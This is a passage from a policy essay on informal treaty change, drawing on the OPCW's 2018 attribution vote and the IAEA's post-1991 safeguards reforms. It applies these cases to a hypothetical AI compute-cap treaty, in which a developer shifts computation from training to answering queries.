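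His case is more persuasive on the step from reporting evidence to naming a culprit, because the annex requires the reporting but does not mention naming anyone. A court that followed the 1949 majority could infer this power from the convention's aim of excluding any use of chemical weapons, but one that followed Hackworth might not. No court has ruled on the question.

The decision did impose one burden on states that had voted against it, which was that they had to help pay for attribution even if they thought it illegal. Contributions to the OPCW are compulsory, and a member that owes two full years' worth loses its vote. Russia complained that the budget had risen by €4 million to pay for the work.

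The dispute spread to other meetings. In November 2018, a review conference held every five years failed to agree on a final document, but the annual conference approved money for the work (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). The team issued its first findings against Syria in 2020. The Executive Council endorsed a response by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. This was one vote more than the required two-thirds majority of all its members. Syria's voting rights were suspended in 2021.

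The team is still working. Its fifth report, in January 2026, dealt with a 2016 attack on the town of Kafr Zita, according to the Syrian human rights group SNHR (2026). In July 2026 members restored Syria's rights, citing the cooperation of the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). Russia had warned that the 2018 vote would threaten the convention's existence. The convention has survived, but its members now decide by consensus much less often than they used to.

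### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The IAEA also expanded its work after a failure, but it asked for new consent to part of the expansion. For two decades, its inspectors had concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme outside the places they normally inspected.

The IAEA first reread its existing agreements, which gave it the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards applied to "all" nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. During the original negotiations, the drafters had rejected a government's proposal to limit inspections to material that the inspected state had reported. The agreements also allowed "special inspections" at additional places if the information a state provided was inadequate. In February 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could check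 whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

A year later, North Korea tested the board's power to demand inspections. Inspectors had found inconsistencies in the country's declaration, and satellite images supplied by another government pointed to two undeclared sites. On 25 February 1993, the board called access to both sites "essential and urgent". It had a good legal argument for the inspections, but North Korea refused and on 12 March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended its departure that June but left in 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

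From December 1993, the agency's staff sorted further reforms by legal basis in a plan called Programme 93+2. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) reports that in June 1995 the board took note of the staff's plan to begin the measures that existing agreements allowed, on the understanding that the staff would consult governments about the details. For the remaining measures, a committee open to all members negotiated a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. The table draws on that report and two of the agency's web pages, its account of the programme and *Strengthening measures*.

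| Subject | Under existing agreements | Only under an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work | At places inspectors could already enter | Beyond declared locations |
| Information from governments | Earlier designs of new plants, and questions about closed ones | The whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste |
| Research and equipment | Little beyond nuclear facilities | Research without nuclear material, and the making and export of sensitive equipment |
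| Visits | Some routine inspections without notice, and special inspections | Broader and more regular access |
| Outside evidence | Satellite images | No new permission needed |

Even the permitted measures took time. By the end of July 1996, the agency had sent a questionnaire about nuclear accounting to 59 states and two regional systems and had received 25 replies.

The Additional Protocol binds only the states that accept it. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying its measures in 2021. The IAEA says it looks for secret activities everywhere, but its policy is to conclude that a country has none only if the country has an Additional Protocol in force. It therefore has the same legal duty in countries without a protocol but is less confident in its findings there.

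The word "all" and the proposal that the drafters rejected are hard to reconcile with some governments' argument that, without the protocol, the agency may check only what they have declared. Other governments object, with more reason, to pressure to adopt the protocol. In a statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, insists that voluntary measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". If the board treated the protocol as compulsory, governments would lose the choice that made this part of the reform consensual.

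### Drift, layering and conversion

These cases fit three kinds of gradual change that political scientists have identified in institutions. In drift, a rule stays the same, but its effect changes because circumstances do. In layering, members add new rules beside the old ones. In conversion, they turn an existing rule or organ to a new purpose. The IAEA's agreements drifted before 1991, since inspectors kept visiting declared sites while the danger grew elsewhere. The Additional Protocol was an example of layering. The 2018 vote was a conversion, because it gave an organisation that had mainly checked stockpiles the further job of naming attackers.

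James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen proposed in 2010 that which type occurs is influenced by whether opponents can veto change and how much discretion people have in applying the rules. Strong vetoes favour layering when the rules are precise and drift when they leave much discretion. Weak vetoes with much discretion favour conversion. The cases fit reasonably well. No state had a veto in the OPCW's Conference, and the convention described the Conference's powers broadly. Each state could refuse the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA could add it only to the agreements of states that accepted it.

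On this theory, a treaty that gave the United States and China each a veto would tend towards drift or layering. Conversion would be a greater risk in a body with majority voting and a broadly worded mandate.

### When capability comes from use

A limit on training does not cover the computation a model uses to answer questions, although developers can make a model more capable by running it for longer. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and Varda legally trains a model with 9 × 10²³. Varda then raises the computation for each answer from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the longer answers are as good as those of a model trained with ten times the computation, Varda has the benefits of a training run nine times the size of the cap.

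These figures are invented, but the hardware would be sufficient. Varda's data centre could produce about twenty of the longer answers every second. In 70 days it would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the run that began the dispute with Merrow, and none of that computation would count as training.

If members do nothing, the treaty drifts. The cap still binds, but it controls less of what makes a model dangerous.

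Layering would mean adding a separate protocol on use, such as one requiring large data centres to report how much computation they use for each task. This would give everyone fair notice of the new duty, but it would leave the gap open in any country that declined to join, and developers could move their heaviest use there.

Conversion could begin with a modest reinterpretation of what counts as training. Developers often collect a model's best long answers and train its successor on them. A tribunal could count the computation spent producing those answers as part of the successor's training. This reading is defensible because the answers shape the new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data already generally counts toward the EU's threshold.

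A ruling that all heavy use of a model counts as training would go much further. Both of MIRI's draft treaties define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and answering a question leaves the parameters unchanged. Under such a definition, the tribunal would be replacing the rule rather than interpreting it, even if it argued that the treaty's purpose is to limit dangerous capabilities and that longer computation produces them as training does. If the treaty left "training" undefined, that argument would be stronger, and a company could not know which computation counted until the tribunal ruled.

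### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to let members overrule a tribunal's reading. The three governments in the North American Free Trade Agreement did this in 2001, when they issued a joint note that narrowed a vague promise of fair treatment for foreign investors. The note bound tribunals, although one tribunal remarked that it looked more like an amendment than an interpretation. The three governments could agree easily because they faced the same kind of lawsuits, but the WTO's members never managed to do the same. They needed a large majority, and Lamp adds that they could not simply reject an interpretation but had to agree on a better one.

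An AI treaty could let members reject a ruling's interpretation of the treaty without first agreeing on a replacement. If two thirds voted to cancel it within 90 days, it would not apply to later cases. But for three months after every important ruling, developers would not know whether to redesign a training run. A longer deadline would make overruling easier but prolong the uncertainty.

Treaties can also stop rulings from setting precedents, so that a broad reading of "training" binds only Varda. This protects other states from a mistaken ruling, but it makes the law less certain and forces later panels to decide the same question again. If each panel independently had a 60 per cent chance of adopting the broad reading, two panels would agree only 52 per cent of the time, and a company that relied on the first ruling could lose the second case. In practice, panels tend to follow earlier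 decisions because parties expect equal treatment.

An expiry clause can apply to a new power as well as to a limit, but renewing the power can be harder than creating it. Russia could end the joint UN-OPCW team with one veto because the Security Council had to renew its mandate. The team's supporters then moved the work to an organisation without vetoes, and the decision they adopted there has no expiry date. An AI body could let a majority renew any power that a majority created, which would still force a debate without letting one opponent block renewal. But an inspection team would find it hard to recruit specialists or plan long investigations if its members' jobs might end every two years.

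Review conferences create less uncertainty because they change nothing unless members agree, but they are slow. A conference held every five years would come far too late for a dispute about a new training method. Review conferences also give objectors little leverage. At the 2018 review conference on chemical weapons, Russia and others were able to block a joint document, but the attribution team kept its mandate and budget.

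A right to withdraw protects a state's consent most completely, but it also does the most damage to everyone else. A government that could leave but stays has, in a sense, accepted the rules as they now stand. That argument is weak for a small country that would lose access to AI chips by leaving. A country with leading developers could threaten to leave and so discourage even well-founded readings of the treaty, as North Korea's reaction to the request for special inspections suggests. Long notice periods reduce this danger but keep an unwilling state under the new reading for longer.

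### What did states agree to?

Defenders of informal change argue that a treaty that cannot adapt soon becomes ineffective. The IAEA's experience supports them, because if the agency had kept its old practices after 1991, it would have continued to miss secret programmes while following every procedure. Refusing to adapt also changes the agreement for states that accepted inspections because they expected their neighbours to be inspected properly. They did not agree to a system that any state could evade by not declaring a site.

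The objection that informal change binds states to duties they never accepted is strongest when a new reading requires governments to do something new. For example, counting all heavy use as training would force members to regulate companies that the original limit did not cover. Kalamanov's use of the argument was less convincing because Syria had already promised never to use chemical weapons and to declare its stocks, and the 2018 decision let inspectors draw more conclusions without giving them the right to enter anywhere new.

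The IAEA followed roughly this rule. Its staff could make more use of the access and information that states already owed them, but new access and new reporting needed a new agreement. The same rule in an AI treaty would let a majority tell inspectors to check the computing logs they already received for signs of forbidden training hidden among ordinary use. Requiring logs from smaller data centres, or limiting use itself, would have to go through the procedure for changing the annex or the treaty. Some governments would still face sanctions because inspectors had found new ways to interpret old records, but only for breaking a rule they had accepted.
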